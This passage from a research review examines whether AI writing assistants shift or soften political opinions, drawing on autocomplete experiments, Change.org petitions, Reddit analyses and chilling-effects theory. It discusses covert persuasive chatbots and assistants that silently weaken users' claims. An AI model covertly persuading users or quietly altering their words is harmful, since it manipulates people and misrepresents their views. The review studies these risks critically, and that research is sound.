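The open argument also shifted opinions by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, close to the nearly half-point shift that autocomplete produced in the study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the chatbot argued against each person's existing view while the autocomplete favored the same side for everyone. Still, an autocomplete box that most people considered balanced seems to have moved opinions about as much as a chatbot that openly tried to change them.

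Co-writing also differs from chat in ways that make the covert chatbot's small effect a poor guide to it. In the covert chats, a suitable subject had to come up first, whereas a landlord writing about the rent freeze has already chosen his subject, and every suggestion he sees is about it. In a chat he can simply disagree with the AI's argument because he reads it as somebody else's, but the words in a letter become his own, and he may have to defend them later.

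Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely than others to think it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company that slanted its autocomplete might not provoke this reaction, because few of the writers in these experiments noticed anything wrong.

The warning from Velez and colleagues also applies to co-writing. Experiments measure the effect of a persuasive situation, but people may seldom be in one. The autocomplete participants wrote about the death penalty or fracking because researchers paid them to. In ordinary use, about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic figures that the paper cites. Only some of those would have involved writing.

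Chat research also gives some evidence of how long such changes last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message, and that 36% to 42% of its immediate effect remained a month later. In the side experiment on social media, the shift had fallen from 0.17 to 0.10 after three weeks. If co-writing behaves like chat, much of its effect would fade within weeks, but daily use of autocomplete would keep renewing it.

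### Politer messages about gun control

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes the assistant that comes closest to softening political expression. In October 2022, the researchers paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws for online conversations. In some pairs, one person had the assistant, which was based on GPT-3. At every other turn, it intercepted that person's message and offered three rewordings: one restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate, and one was just more polite. The person could send any of these, edit them or keep the original.

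People accepted two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. The rewordings they chose contained more hedges, more positive emotion and more signs of agreement than the original messages, but the subjects did not change.

The conversations improved mainly for the assistant users' partners. Partners who received at least one reworded message rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher and were about 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents on gun policy in general. This gain in respect was roughly 6 points in conversations that ran to the full intended length, but only 44% of participants were in one. The people who used the assistant did not find their conversations significantly better, although they too became more respectful of opponents. The researchers found no lasting effects when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

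Views on gun policy moved slightly in conversations with and without the assistant, but the assistant didn't move either person's views further. So people sent more hedged messages as their own words and apparently kept their opinions. This is mildly reassuring, but the intervention was mild too. The researchers designed the rewordings to leave each person's position intact, so "I see why you worry about safety, but I oppose this law" would count as a success, since it softens the tone and keeps the claim. Each user also saw only about four prompts, on an issue where many Americans have firm views.

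The measure may also have been too coarse. The question the researchers used to pair people offered three answers: gun laws should be stricter, are about right, or should be less strict. If they measured changes the same way, a person who went from furious about gun laws to mildly dissatisfied would have given the same answer both times.

No one appears to have repeated this experiment directly, but a later one used a similar assistant in groups. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) had 711 people discuss divisive subjects in small chat groups that they could leave or join between rounds. Some received suggestions from GPT-4o that argued for their stance "firmly rather than seeking compromise". Others received suggestions that kept their stance but looked for common ground. For example, one suggestion called children's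 safety "key" and then argued for supporting migrants.

The conciliatory suggestions made the conversations more positive, and people with different opinions became more likely to share a group. Participants became more positive even in messages they wrote without AI. But only 6.4% of all participants, across every version of the experiment, changed their stated stance at any point. Small changes could have gone unrecorded because participants had to choose to update their stance. Like the gun study, this one suggests that an assistant can make people more conciliatory without changing which side they are on. Huq and colleagues did not test whether the suggestions made people less sure of their opinions.

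### The missing experiment

The autocomplete tools that changed opinions all suggested text that favored one side, while the conciliatory tools were designed to preserve the user's position. No published experiment seems to have given people an assistant that hedged their claims or added opposing arguments, and then measured whether their opinions became milder.

Some studies came close. *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication* (Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2023) compared hesitant autocomplete with self-assured autocomplete, but its participants were asking for a promotion, and it measured feelings such as control over the text. Abdulhai and colleagues gave their essay writers questionnaires about AI, creativity and writing preferences before and after the task, but didn't ask whether money leads to happiness. That question would have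 shown whether people with access to the model had become more neutral themselves. The side experiment by Velez and colleagues included a balanced chatbot only as the comparison for the favorable one, so it can't show the effect of balance on its own.

The existing results are most relevant to directional drift. In the test by Tsirtsis and colleagues, models turned tweets against feminism into tweets in favor of it. This resembles the slanted autocomplete and could influence users in a similar way. The effect of a single text would probably be smaller. In the social media study, 86% of the full sentences that GPT-3 suggested supported its assigned side, and few ordinary assistants are likely to be so consistent. *Reactive Writers* also cautions that the persuasive effects may depend on an opinionated assistant.

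The proposed mechanisms predict different effects of softening. Self-perception suggests that milder words could produce milder views, especially in someone who had not thought much about the issue. Cognitive dissonance suggests little change, because a landlord who thinks the freeze is theft also thinks it is unfair, so calling it unfair contradicts nothing he believes. The effect of biased scanning depends on whether the assistant's additions bring new arguments to mind, as a paragraph about tenants facing eviction does but the word "may" does not. A neutralizing assistant might therefore change opinions more than one that only hedges, but it could also provoke the landlord into arguing back, as one writer in the interviews did.

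An experiment could test these predictions by randomly assigning people to write without AI or with one of three assistants: one that preserves the strength of their claims, one that hedges them, or one that adds opposing arguments. Studies so far have looked for movement toward the AI's side, but this experiment would need to measure each person's distance from the middle. Otherwise, if people on both sides became milder, their shifts would cancel out in the average, as with edited tweets. The group without AI would be essential because people who give extreme answers tend to give slightly milder ones when asked again.

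It would also need many participants, because hedging probably has a weaker effect than one-sided argument. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about 390 people. A shift of 0.1 takes about 1,570 per group, or nearly 6,300 people for all four groups. Asking for opinions in advance, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did, would reduce that number, because the researchers could compare people's answers with their own earlier ones.

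## Published petitions, comments, op-eds and speeches

Softening is hardest to measure in published text, where it matters most, because a researcher can read the landlord's published letter but not the draft he gave the assistant. Studies of published text instead compare periods, places or groups of writers, and most have to estimate which texts involved AI. They show that AI use has spread quickly in some kinds of political writing and that an AI tool made petitions more alike, but none establishes whether people's demands have become milder.

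### How much political writing involves AI

Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed 4.30 million conversations between people and chatbots from 2023 to 2025. Politics came up in 3.9% of them. Users sent 248,935 political messages. They asked for help with writing or drafting in 13.0% of these messages, for the chatbot to summarize, translate or otherwise process a document in 11.8%, and only for information in nearly two-thirds.

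That is about 32,000 writing requests, or seven to eight for every thousand conversations. The share is small, but ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, according to OpenAI figures that Zu cites. If only one message in a thousand asked for political writing, that would be 18 million requests a week.

Many of those drafts would contain no contested claim, because Zu defines politics broadly. The definition would cover both the landlord's letter about the rent freeze and his request for help with an official form. The program that sorted the messages also tended to overcount political ones. In a test sample, human coders disagreed with 23% of its "political" labels.

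The conversations aren't a representative sample either. They come from people who agreed to share their data, tried out models on a comparison site or published a link to their chat. The political share ranged from 3.3% in the first group to 18.7% in the last. Anthropic's September 2026 figure for Claude, 5.75%, falls within that range but uses a different definition. Neither count covers suggestions built into email programs and word processors, where people may never type a request.

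In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 44,803 opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* through Pangram, a commercial AI-writing detector. It flagged 0.1% of the pieces from 2022 as partly or fully AI-written, and 3.4% of those from 2025. For summer 2025, it flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of other articles in the same papers.

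Most of the 219 writers with a flagged piece were occasional contributors. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while the rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5%. So AI use is most common among people who write op-eds to argue for their own cause. Politics and government were the subject of 57% of the opinion pieces. About 87% of the pieces flagged that summer mixed human and AI passages. Pangram can't distinguish between passages a model wrote from scratch and passages the writer drafted and a model polished.

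In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) found that undisclosed AI use rose steadily in both the British and Swedish parliaments from 2022 onward. The British texts were written statements, which ministers mostly use for announcements. The Swedish texts were motions, in which members of parliament propose what the state should do, so the motions probably contain more contested claims that an assistant could soften.

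### How far to trust the detectors

To train their detector, Suvanto and colleagues took 1,400 pre-ChatGPT texts from each parliament. They had a model summarize each text, then had a model write a new version from the summary. The detector learned to tell the new versions from the originals, so it recognizes text that a model has written from a short outline. It may miss a motion that a politician wrote and a model lightly edited, and in such edits a model might keep a claim but weaken it. The new versions also came from recent models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini, whose writing may differ from that of the chatbots politicians used in 2023.

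False alarms are easier to measure, because few people used language models for writing before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A detector that flags an older text has almost certainly made a mistake. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, or 0.1%, so false alarms explain very little of the 3.4% flagged in 2025. The check is useful because some of the researchers are affiliated with Pangram's maker. A second detector, GPTZero, agreed with 78% of Pangram's AI labels in a sample of news articles, and the researchers think most of the disagreement came from how the two programs treat mixed texts.

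An AI-writing detector can do much worse on real text than on its test set. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) built one for the petition website Change.org. It classified 99% of its test petitions correctly, yet it flagged 8.8% of real petitions from early 2022. In one week of December 2023, it flagged 67.9% of petitions in countries where Change.org offered an AI writing tool, and 27.7% in Australia, which didn't have the tool yet.

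The false-alarm rate from early 2022, 8.8%, allows a rough correction. If a share *p* of petitions involve AI and the detector catches all of them, it will flag *p* + 0.088(1 − *p*) of the total. It flagged 0.679 in the countries with the tool, which gives a *p* of about 0.65, and 0.277 in Australia, which gives about 0.21. People in Australia were presumably using ChatGPT or something similar.

### The Change.org experiment

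Change.org also provides the best evidence of how AI affects published political text. In 2023 it added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that turns a short description of a cause into a full petition. Everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada had access from the beginning of October, but Australians got it eleven weeks later. The delay created a *natural experiment*, in which events outside the researchers' control give one group something that a similar group lacks.

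Corpus and colleagues collected 1.5 million petitions and used a method called *difference in differences*, which subtracts the change in one place from the change in another. Comparing American petitions only before and after the launch would mix the tool's effect with everything else that changed that autumn, and comparing them only with Australian petitions would mix it with lasting differences between the countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the typical petition grew from 110 words to 170 in the United States and from 105 to 111 in Australia. The American rise is 60 words, but 6 of those would probably have come anyway, so the tool's estimated effect is 54 words.

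This works only if the countries would have followed the same trend without the tool, as they did for the 65 weeks before Change.org began testing it. The researchers left out the six months of testing because they couldn't tell who had access. They also compared writers by whether they had access to the tool, not whether they used it, so the main results don't depend on the detector.

| Measure | Before the tool | Effect of access |
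|---|---|---|
| Length of the median petition | 110 words | +54 words |
| Reading level | Grade 8 | +1.5 grades |
| Variety of words within a petition, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| Average similarity between petitions | 0.24 | +0.056 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points (could be chance) |

Individual petitions used a wider vocabulary, but petitions posted in the same country and week became 23% more similar to one another, based on comparing the embeddings of every pair. The result agrees with the tests in which models made Reddit stories more uniform, and it is more realistic because these writers decided for themselves whether to use the tool and what to publish. More of the petitions from Britain, Canada and Australia also used recognizably American English.

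The word "implement" gives an especially clear sign that the tool was responsible. It appeared in fewer than 1% of petition titles before the launch and in 4% to 5% afterwards. The jump came in October in the three countries that got the tool first, and around December in Australia. When Change.org briefly switched the tool to a different model in mid-2024, petitions in several countries became much shorter.

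Using the tool probably changed petitions more than these figures suggest, because about a third of the petitions in the countries with access apparently involved no AI, while a fifth of the Australian ones did involve it. The tool had no significant effect on the word count of petitions about government, perhaps because they were already longer, but most other features of their writing still changed.

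### Better writing but no more support

The tool seems to have improved the writing. Fourteen graduate students rated 417 petitions on five-point scales, and average writing quality rose from 2.73 before the launch to 3.43 after it, while persuasiveness rose from 2.46 to 3.12. But the petitions attracted no more support. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3. The number of people writing petitions didn't change detectably, so an influx of careless newcomers can't explain the result.

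The tool may even have harmed some political petitions, but the evidence is mixed. Significantly fewer petitions on civic topics such as the environment, civil rights and public safety reached the researchers' minimum thresholds for support of one comment or ten signatures. A separate analysis of petitions about government found no significant change.

Corpus and colleagues also followed 4,611 people who wrote at least two petitions. In every group, the second petition had lower odds of getting a comment than the first. The odds fell by 25% among people who gained access to the tool in between, by 34% among those who had it both times, and by 18% among those who never had it, though the 18% drop could be chance. Gaining access can't explain the drop among people who already had the tool, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the tool made comments less likely.

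The researchers suggest three reasons why better writing did not bring more support, though they tested none of them directly. The tool may improve the wording without adding substance, since it lacks information about the street or school a petition concerns, and titles did become slightly less concrete. Readers may have suspected AI use and trusted the petition less, although Change.org didn't tell them that a petition might be AI-written. Writers may also have felt less attached to a text they hadn't written and shared it less, which would matter because petitions depend heavily on promotion outside the site.

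Another possibility is that the quality of the writing never affected comments as much as it seemed to. Before the tool launched, well-written petitions got more comments, but this may be because committed people both wrote better petitions and promoted them harder. Once a tool can produce an equally good petition in a minute, good writing no longer shows who is committed. This would explain why writing quality predicted comments before the launch but not after.

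### Whether the demands changed

Corpus and colleagues measured the petitions' topics and sentiment, but did not measure stance or compare demands. The mix of topics barely changed. Sentiment became more positive and the share of neutral language fell, while petitions clustered more tightly around a modest level of negative language. The rise in positive sentiment fits the laboratory finding that AI edits add positive words. But the sentiment figures compare petitions from before the tool's testing with those from 2024, when Australia also had the tool, so there is no control group to rule out other causes.

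The new vocabulary in petition titles doesn't necessarily mean that demands softened. The most common verbs had been short ones such as "stop" and "let", and then "implement" and "establish" became much more common. If the landlord's "Stop the rent freeze" became "Implement fair rent policies", the title would lose his demand, and a tenant could happily sign it. But "stop" remained about as common as before, so the longer verbs didn't simply replace it. The longer verbs can also express strong demands, as in "Implement a total ban".

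The researchers already have much of the data they would need to find out whether AI softened the petitions. To sort petitions by topic, they had GPT-4o mini summarize each petition's main claim in one sentence. They could score those summaries for strength and use Australia as the control, provided that summarizing the claims didn't also soften them. Change.org could run a better test if it has kept the short descriptions that users typed, by comparing each one with the petition that the user published. The answer matters more now than in 2023 because, by early 2026, some visitors to the home page could no longer choose to start a petition without AI.

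### Reddit after ChatGPT

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, tried to measure political position on r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. They concluded that after ChatGPT's release, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' comments more conservative, while the discussion became less hostile. This resembles the British experiment, in which AI-assisted writers seemed more extreme but less angry. The Reddit study is far larger, covering 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people, but its evidence of polarization is weak.

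The researchers scored each comment by looking for phrases that one party used more than the other in the 2021 *Congressional Record*, which publishes speeches from the US Congress. "Gun violence" counts as liberal, for example, and "gas prices" as conservative. Scores run from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). They classed people as liberal-leaning, conservative-leaning or neutral by averaging the scores of everything each person posted between June 1 and December 1, 2021.

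They then compared the three months before November 30, 2022, when ChatGPT was released, with the three months after it. The same months a year earlier served as the control, because seasonal changes should appear in both years. Relative to the earlier year, liberal-leaning authors moved 0.0030 toward the liberal end and conservative-leaning authors moved 0.0026 toward the conservative end.

Wang and colleagues calculate that a shift of this size would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. This is because at least half of all comments score exactly 0, so even a tiny move from 0 makes a comment more extreme than many others.

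### Polarization that came from the comparison year

The study's main results also show what each group did each year. In this table, autumn 2021 is the starting point, and higher numbers are more conservative.

| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021 to February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September to November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
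| December 2022 to February 2023 (after ChatGPT) | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

Neither group became noticeably more extreme after ChatGPT's release. Liberal-leaning authors moved 0.0001 to the left, and conservative-leaning authors moved 0.0003 toward the center. Nearly all of the reported polarization comes from the comparison year, when both groups moved 0.0029 toward the center. The calculation is based on the assumption that this earlier move was normal for the season and would have happened again without ChatGPT.

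Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a departure from the earlier pattern, not an absolute divergence. The earlier pattern probably wasn't seasonal. A more likely cause is *regression to the mean*: people selected for an unusual score tend to score closer to average the next time. The researchers sorted commenters using comments from June to December 1, 2021, which includes the table's starting point, autumn 2021.

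Suppose the landlord mentioned "gas prices" once that October. The comment would help classify him as conservative-leaning and would also raise his average score for the autumn. By January he might be writing about football and scoring 0, so he would seem more moderate even though he had only changed the subject. Comments from autumn 2022 were not used to classify people, so no such drop followed that autumn.

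Regression to the mean also explains why people who seldom commented seemed to polarize most, which the researchers attribute to heavier use of AI. An average of three comments depends much more on chance than an average of three hundred, so these people should also show the most regression. They moved 0.0084 (liberals) and 0.0073 (conservatives) toward the center in the comparison year, and 0.0002 or less in the year of ChatGPT's release. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared a year earlier, both groups seemed to become more moderate. They took this as evidence against an existing trend toward polarization, but regression to the mean would produce the same result.

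The signs of AI use among infrequent commenters have the same problem. Their comments grew by about three words relative to the earlier year, which the researchers take as a sign of AI, but the length of their comments hardly changed in ChatGPT's year alone. The researchers could remove most of this problem by sorting authors by the comments they made before September 2021, and they already have the kind of data this requires.

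### Whether assisted comments echo the post

Wang and colleagues propose that AI polarizes discussion by agreeing with whatever it answers. If a liberal uses ChatGPT to answer a liberal post, the reply will endorse the post and push the thread further left, while the same person's reply to a conservative post will concede something to it and seem more moderate. People on social media mostly talk to their own side, so the polarizing effect should outweigh the moderating one. As the researchers expected, the replies most likely to involve AI moved further from their author's usual score toward the post's side than other replies did.

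Language models tend to agree with their users, but the user here is the person writing the reply, who may want to attack the post. If a landlord pastes in a tenant's argument and asks for a rebuttal, an agreeable assistant will write it.

The evidence for echoing also depends on knowing which replies involved AI. The researchers used an older OpenAI detector and labelled the 30% of comments with the lowest "human" scores as AI-assisted. The detector clearly performed poorly on Reddit comments. The median comment scored only 0.165 on a scale where 1 means human, although three of the four periods in the study came before ChatGPT's release. A comment that its writer credited to ChatGPT scored 0.13, close to the median.

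Comments with the AI-assisted label were longer and more predictable than the rest. A longer reply has more room for partisan phrases, and a reply to a post about gun violence is likely to repeat "gun violence" whether or not it agrees. The scoring method would count that repetition as moving toward the post's side. People could check whether AI-assisted replies really agree more by reading a sample and labeling each one as agreeing or disagreeing.

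Formal wording could make a comment look politically slanted in the same way. "The feds" is not on the researchers' published lists, but an assistant that changes it to "federal law enforcement" adds a phrase listed as Republican. "Health care system" is listed as Democratic, "national security" as Republican, and "federal income tax" as both. If AI makes comments sound more like speeches in Congress, the scores could move away from 0 while people's opinions stay the same.

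The researchers compared their scores with those of seven programs that classify political text, and the closest match explained only about 0.1% of the variation. The method also attributes 3.5 million comments to conservative-leaning authors and 2.2 million to liberal-leaning ones, which is surprising for a forum with a reputation for leaning left.

### A slightly calmer forum

The fall in hostility is more credible than the polarization, because the researchers didn't sort people by hostility and the fall coincided with ChatGPT's arrival. But it is very small, around 1% for both toxicity and hostility. They measured toxicity with a program that predicts how many people would call a comment toxic, and hostility by how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate". Toxicity fell by about 0.002 from an average of 0.173, and hostility by about 0.004 from an average of 0.504. Scores for anger,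 fear, sadness and surprise showed no consistent change.

ChatGPT may not have caused even this drop in hostility. The United States held midterm elections on November 8, 2022, so the three months before ChatGPT's release included the end of a campaign, while the three months afterward did not. The comparison year had no national election. Hostility also fell in comments that the detector classified as human-written, and it fell most among frequent commenters, who showed fewer signs of using AI.

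Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI comments encouraged everyone else to be polite. That could happen eventually, but ChatGPT had been out for at most three months, and its users had probably posted too few comments to make such a large forum more polite. The end of an election campaign, by contrast, would have affected everyone at once.

### Where softening could be measured

The petitions' greater similarity and more positive sentiment don't show whether their claims changed in strength. Researchers who score the strength of claims in published texts also need to study a setting where enough people use AI for an effect to be visible.

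Any effect of AI would be hard to detect in average scores for newspaper opinion pieces. In the British experiment, AI made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. If it did the same to the 3.4% of opinion pieces that Pangram flagged in 2025, the average piece would move by 0.15 points. On Change.org, access to the tool raised the share of petitions involving AI by about 44 percentage points, so the same effect would move the average petition by about 2 points, and Australia is available for comparison. A softening effect of the same size would be equally easy to detect there.

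Following individual writers would make more sense for newspapers and parliaments. Many politicians published op-eds or motions before 2022 and still do. Readers who didn't know the date or the author could rate how strongly each text argues its case, and researchers could check whether a writer's claims weakened when signs of AI use appeared. In parliaments, they could also look at votes. If a member's motions became milder while their votes stayed the same, the member's writing probably changed rather than their opinions.

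## Research on chilling effects and self-censorship

If a politician's motions become milder while their votes stay the same, they may have started using AI or become more afraid of speaking plainly. Lawyers and social scientists were studying this fear and its chilling effects long before chatbots existed. Their research helps explain how a chatbot's refusal might make users more cautious, but an edit that the chatbot doesn't mention can weaken a claim without making anyone afraid.

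### Fear of the law

The standard legal account comes from *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), in which the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that fear of punishment and uncertainty about what a court will decide together deter lawful speech. Even people who are sure their words are legal have to consider that a judge might disagree, and that winning a case takes time and money.

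Suppose, with invented numbers, that the landlord thinks there is a 1% chance a councillor will sue him for calling the rent freeze "theft", and that defending himself would cost $20,000. The expected cost of using the word is $200. If using it is worth less than that to him, he will leave it out, even though he would probably win the lawsuit.

The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It warned that if critics of officials had to prove every fact in court, they would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone". The disputed text was an advertisement that supporters of the civil rights movement had paid the newspaper to print, so the publisher's fear of liability mattered as well as the speakers'.

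Jonathon Penney, also a legal scholar, argues in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) that Schauer's account assumes people calculate more than they do. People often don't know the law, and many don't weigh the pros and cons before they act. Penney cites a review of deterrence research that found the effects of deterrence to be "modest to negligible". Most of that research is about crime, though, and a newspaper whose lawyers check its articles knows the law much better than a typical burglar. Schauer's account may therefore describe AI companies, which have legal departments, better than it describes their users.

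### Conformity to a perceived norm

Penney proposes that chilling is mainly a form of conformity, in which people who are unsure what they may say copy what others do. They may fall silent, or they may keep talking but say something more acceptable. On Schauer's account, the landlord deletes "theft" because he fears a lawsuit, whereas on Penney's he writes "unfair" because that seems to be how people write to the council.

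Penney relies partly on a classic 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. People sat in a dark room and estimated how far a point of light had moved. The light was still but seemed to move, so there was no obvious right answer. People's estimates varied when they were alone. In groups of three, they heard one another's answers and converged on a similar distance, and they kept to the group's answer when Sherif later tested them alone.

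The two accounts lead to different predictions. Penney expects a general law to have little chilling effect and a threat aimed at one person to have a much larger one. He also expects conformity to make speech harsher where harshness is the norm, as in some online forums. This flexibility is a weakness, because silence, milder speech and angrier speech could all count as conformity. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to measure what people think the norm is before observing how they behave.

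Norton (2025), in *Fear and Free Speech*, writes that people who fear government punishment often express themselves less or differently. Milder wording alone therefore can't show whether a writer feared the law or was following a norm.

### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined whether people avoided sensitive subjects on Wikipedia after June 2013, when newspapers began to publish documents from former contractor Edward Snowden about mass online surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). It covered 48 articles that matched terrorism keywords the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". These articles had more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

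Average monthly views fell by 19% after the disclosures, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. That fall could have reflected a decline that had already begun, so Penney also used an *interrupted time series*, which fits one line to the months before an event and another to the months after it, then measures the jump between the lines and the change in slope. The immediate drop was more than 30%. It was just under 25% without the article on Hamas, which had enormous traffic during two wars in Gaza.

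Penney then compared the 30 articles most likely to raise privacy concerns with other groups of articles.

| Wikipedia articles | Immediate drop in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism (30 articles) | 26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies (23 articles) | 19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges (34 articles) | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

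If terrorism articles would have lost 15% of their views anyway, the disclosures account for only about 11 of the 26 percentage points. Views of domestic security articles fell by almost as much as views of terrorism articles, and the fact that only one of the two drops was statistically significant doesn't prove that the groups differ. The contrast became clearer when Penney corrected for the tendency of neighboring months to have similar traffic, which put the drop at 25% for terrorism articles and 7% for security articles.

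News could explain part of the remaining gap. Bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people in April 2013, and interest in terrorism may still have been returning to normal in June. Articles about bridges and government agencies would not have shown the same rise and fall. News can affect traffic strongly. During the war in Gaza in July 2014, the Hamas article had 1.2 million views, compared with about 72,000 in a typical month.

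The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Without the Hamas article, views grew by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures and shrank by about 26,000 a month afterward. With that article included, the trend did not change significantly. There was good reason to remove such an unusual article, but a long-term effect that depends on removing one article out of 48 is uncertain.

Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). He interprets this as a sign that people would avoid the topics, but the average is slightly closer to "very unlikely" than to "very likely."

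Even so, the study recorded what people did, while much research on self-censorship relies on what people say they would do. Penney notes that Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect on Google, where searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5% after the disclosures. Both studies measured what people looked up. People who avoid reading about a subject may also write less about it, but neither study tested that.

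### The spiral of silence

In 1974 the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people fear isolation, so they constantly judge which opinions are popular. Those who think they are in the minority speak less, which makes their side look even smaller, so more of them fall silent. She called this the *spiral of silence*. Beliefs about what other people think are enough to cause it, even without laws or surveillance.

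*The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) combined 66 studies of how people's willingness to express a political opinion relates to how much support they think it has. Combining studies reduces the influence of chance, but it can't establish cause if the original studies were one-time surveys. Silence may itself lead people to underestimate support for their views, because those who rarely discuss politics rarely hear anyone agree with them.

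In *Observing the "Spiral" in the Spiral of Silence*, Jörg Matthes surveyed the same people three times about unemployment. As spiral of silence theory predicts, people tended to become more willing to express their opinion when they came to see it as more popular. Lasting differences between people, such as shyness, can't easily explain this, but a dramatic news event could if it changed both how popular an opinion seemed and how willing people were to express it.

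### A reminder that the NSA is watching

Elizabeth Stoycheff studied the spiral of silence under surveillance in an experiment published in 2016. She showed 255 American adults a made-up Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State. Before seeing the post, 121 of them, chosen at random, saw a reminder that the NSA monitors individual citizens' online activities. The reminder appeared three times during the study. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to like the post, share it, comment on it or write their own. They also said what they thought of the airstrikes and what they thought most Americans believed.

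The reminder did not make people less willing to speak overall, and it had no clear effect on people who thought they were in the minority. An effect appeared only when Stoycheff also considered whether participants thought surveillance was justified. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports that supporters of surveillance who knew they were being watched spoke up more when they agreed with the majority and less when they didn't. People who merely tolerated surveillance showed the same pattern more weakly. These two groups made up most of the participants.

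Penney cites the experiment as evidence that reminders of monitoring chill minority opinions, which makes the result sound more general than it was. A pattern that depends on three things is hard to establish with 255 people. Stoycheff also asked participants about surveillance after the reminder, so the reminder could have changed their answers. If it did, the supporters of surveillance who saw the reminder may have differed from those who didn't. Participants also only predicted what they would do about an imaginary post.

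If the pattern is real, it fits conformity better than fear. People who approve of surveillance often say they have nothing to hide, so they seem unlikely to expect punishment for commenting on a news story. They may care more about agreeing with authorities or the majority.

### Doubts about the size of chilling effects

Researchers can't observe what people would have said without a threat, so any estimate of a chilling effect depends on a comparison. Penney quotes Schauer's admission that the theory's assumptions about behavior were "most likely unprovable". The Supreme Court was also skeptical in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), ruling that people who feared NSA surveillance could not sue over it because the harm they expected was too speculative.

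Surveys give larger numbers but are harder to interpret. According to figures Penney cites, 28% of writers surveyed in 2013 by PEN, a writers' organization, said fear of surveillance had led them to curtail or avoid certain online activities. In a 2014 Pew survey, 86% of people were willing to discuss the NSA disclosures in person, but only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about them. Some of that gap must come from ordinary habits, since many people discuss things in person that they would never post.

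Many people say they worry about privacy but share personal details freely, and some researchers expect any chilling effect to fade as users get used to being watched. The studies of Wikipedia and Google make it hard to claim that surveillance has no effect, but they don't show that the effect is large or lasting.

### How hidden opinions mislead others

The economist Timur Kuran used the term *preference falsification* for when people go beyond staying silent and misstate their views because of social pressure. This makes public opinion look different from what people privately think. It also misleads the people doing it, because they can't see that others are pretending too.

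When people claim to hold the opposite view, they shift the apparent balance of opinion twice as far as when they stay silent. Suppose that 60 of a town's 100 landlords and tenants privately oppose a rent freeze and 40 support it. If 20 opponents say nothing, the two sides look equal, at 40 each. If those 20 say they support the freeze, it appears to have a majority of 60 to 40.

Kuran used this idea to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Many people had pretended to accept communist rule, so neither the governments nor their opponents knew how little support it had. Once some people protested openly, others found it safer to admit what they thought. The explanation is plausible but difficult to test, because people who hide their views from their neighbors may also hide them from researchers.

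If an assistant changes "theft" to "may be unfair" in the landlord's letter and he doesn't notice, the council will underestimate his opposition just as it would if he had hidden it. But he would still give his real opinion if someone asked.

### Silent edits

A silent edit is not strictly a chilling effect, because the landlord has not held anything back and can't be afraid of a change he hasn't seen. The British experiment by Röttger and colleagues showed that writers do let unwanted changes through, although on average those changes made them seem more extreme.

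If a company trains its model to avoid strong accusations because it fears lawsuits or angry politicians, Schauer's account describes the company well. The landlord's letter then becomes milder because of a risk that he never considered and that may not apply to him. The newspaper in *Sullivan* was in a similar position to the company, but an advertiser knows when a newspaper rejects his text, while the landlord may not know that the model softened his letter.

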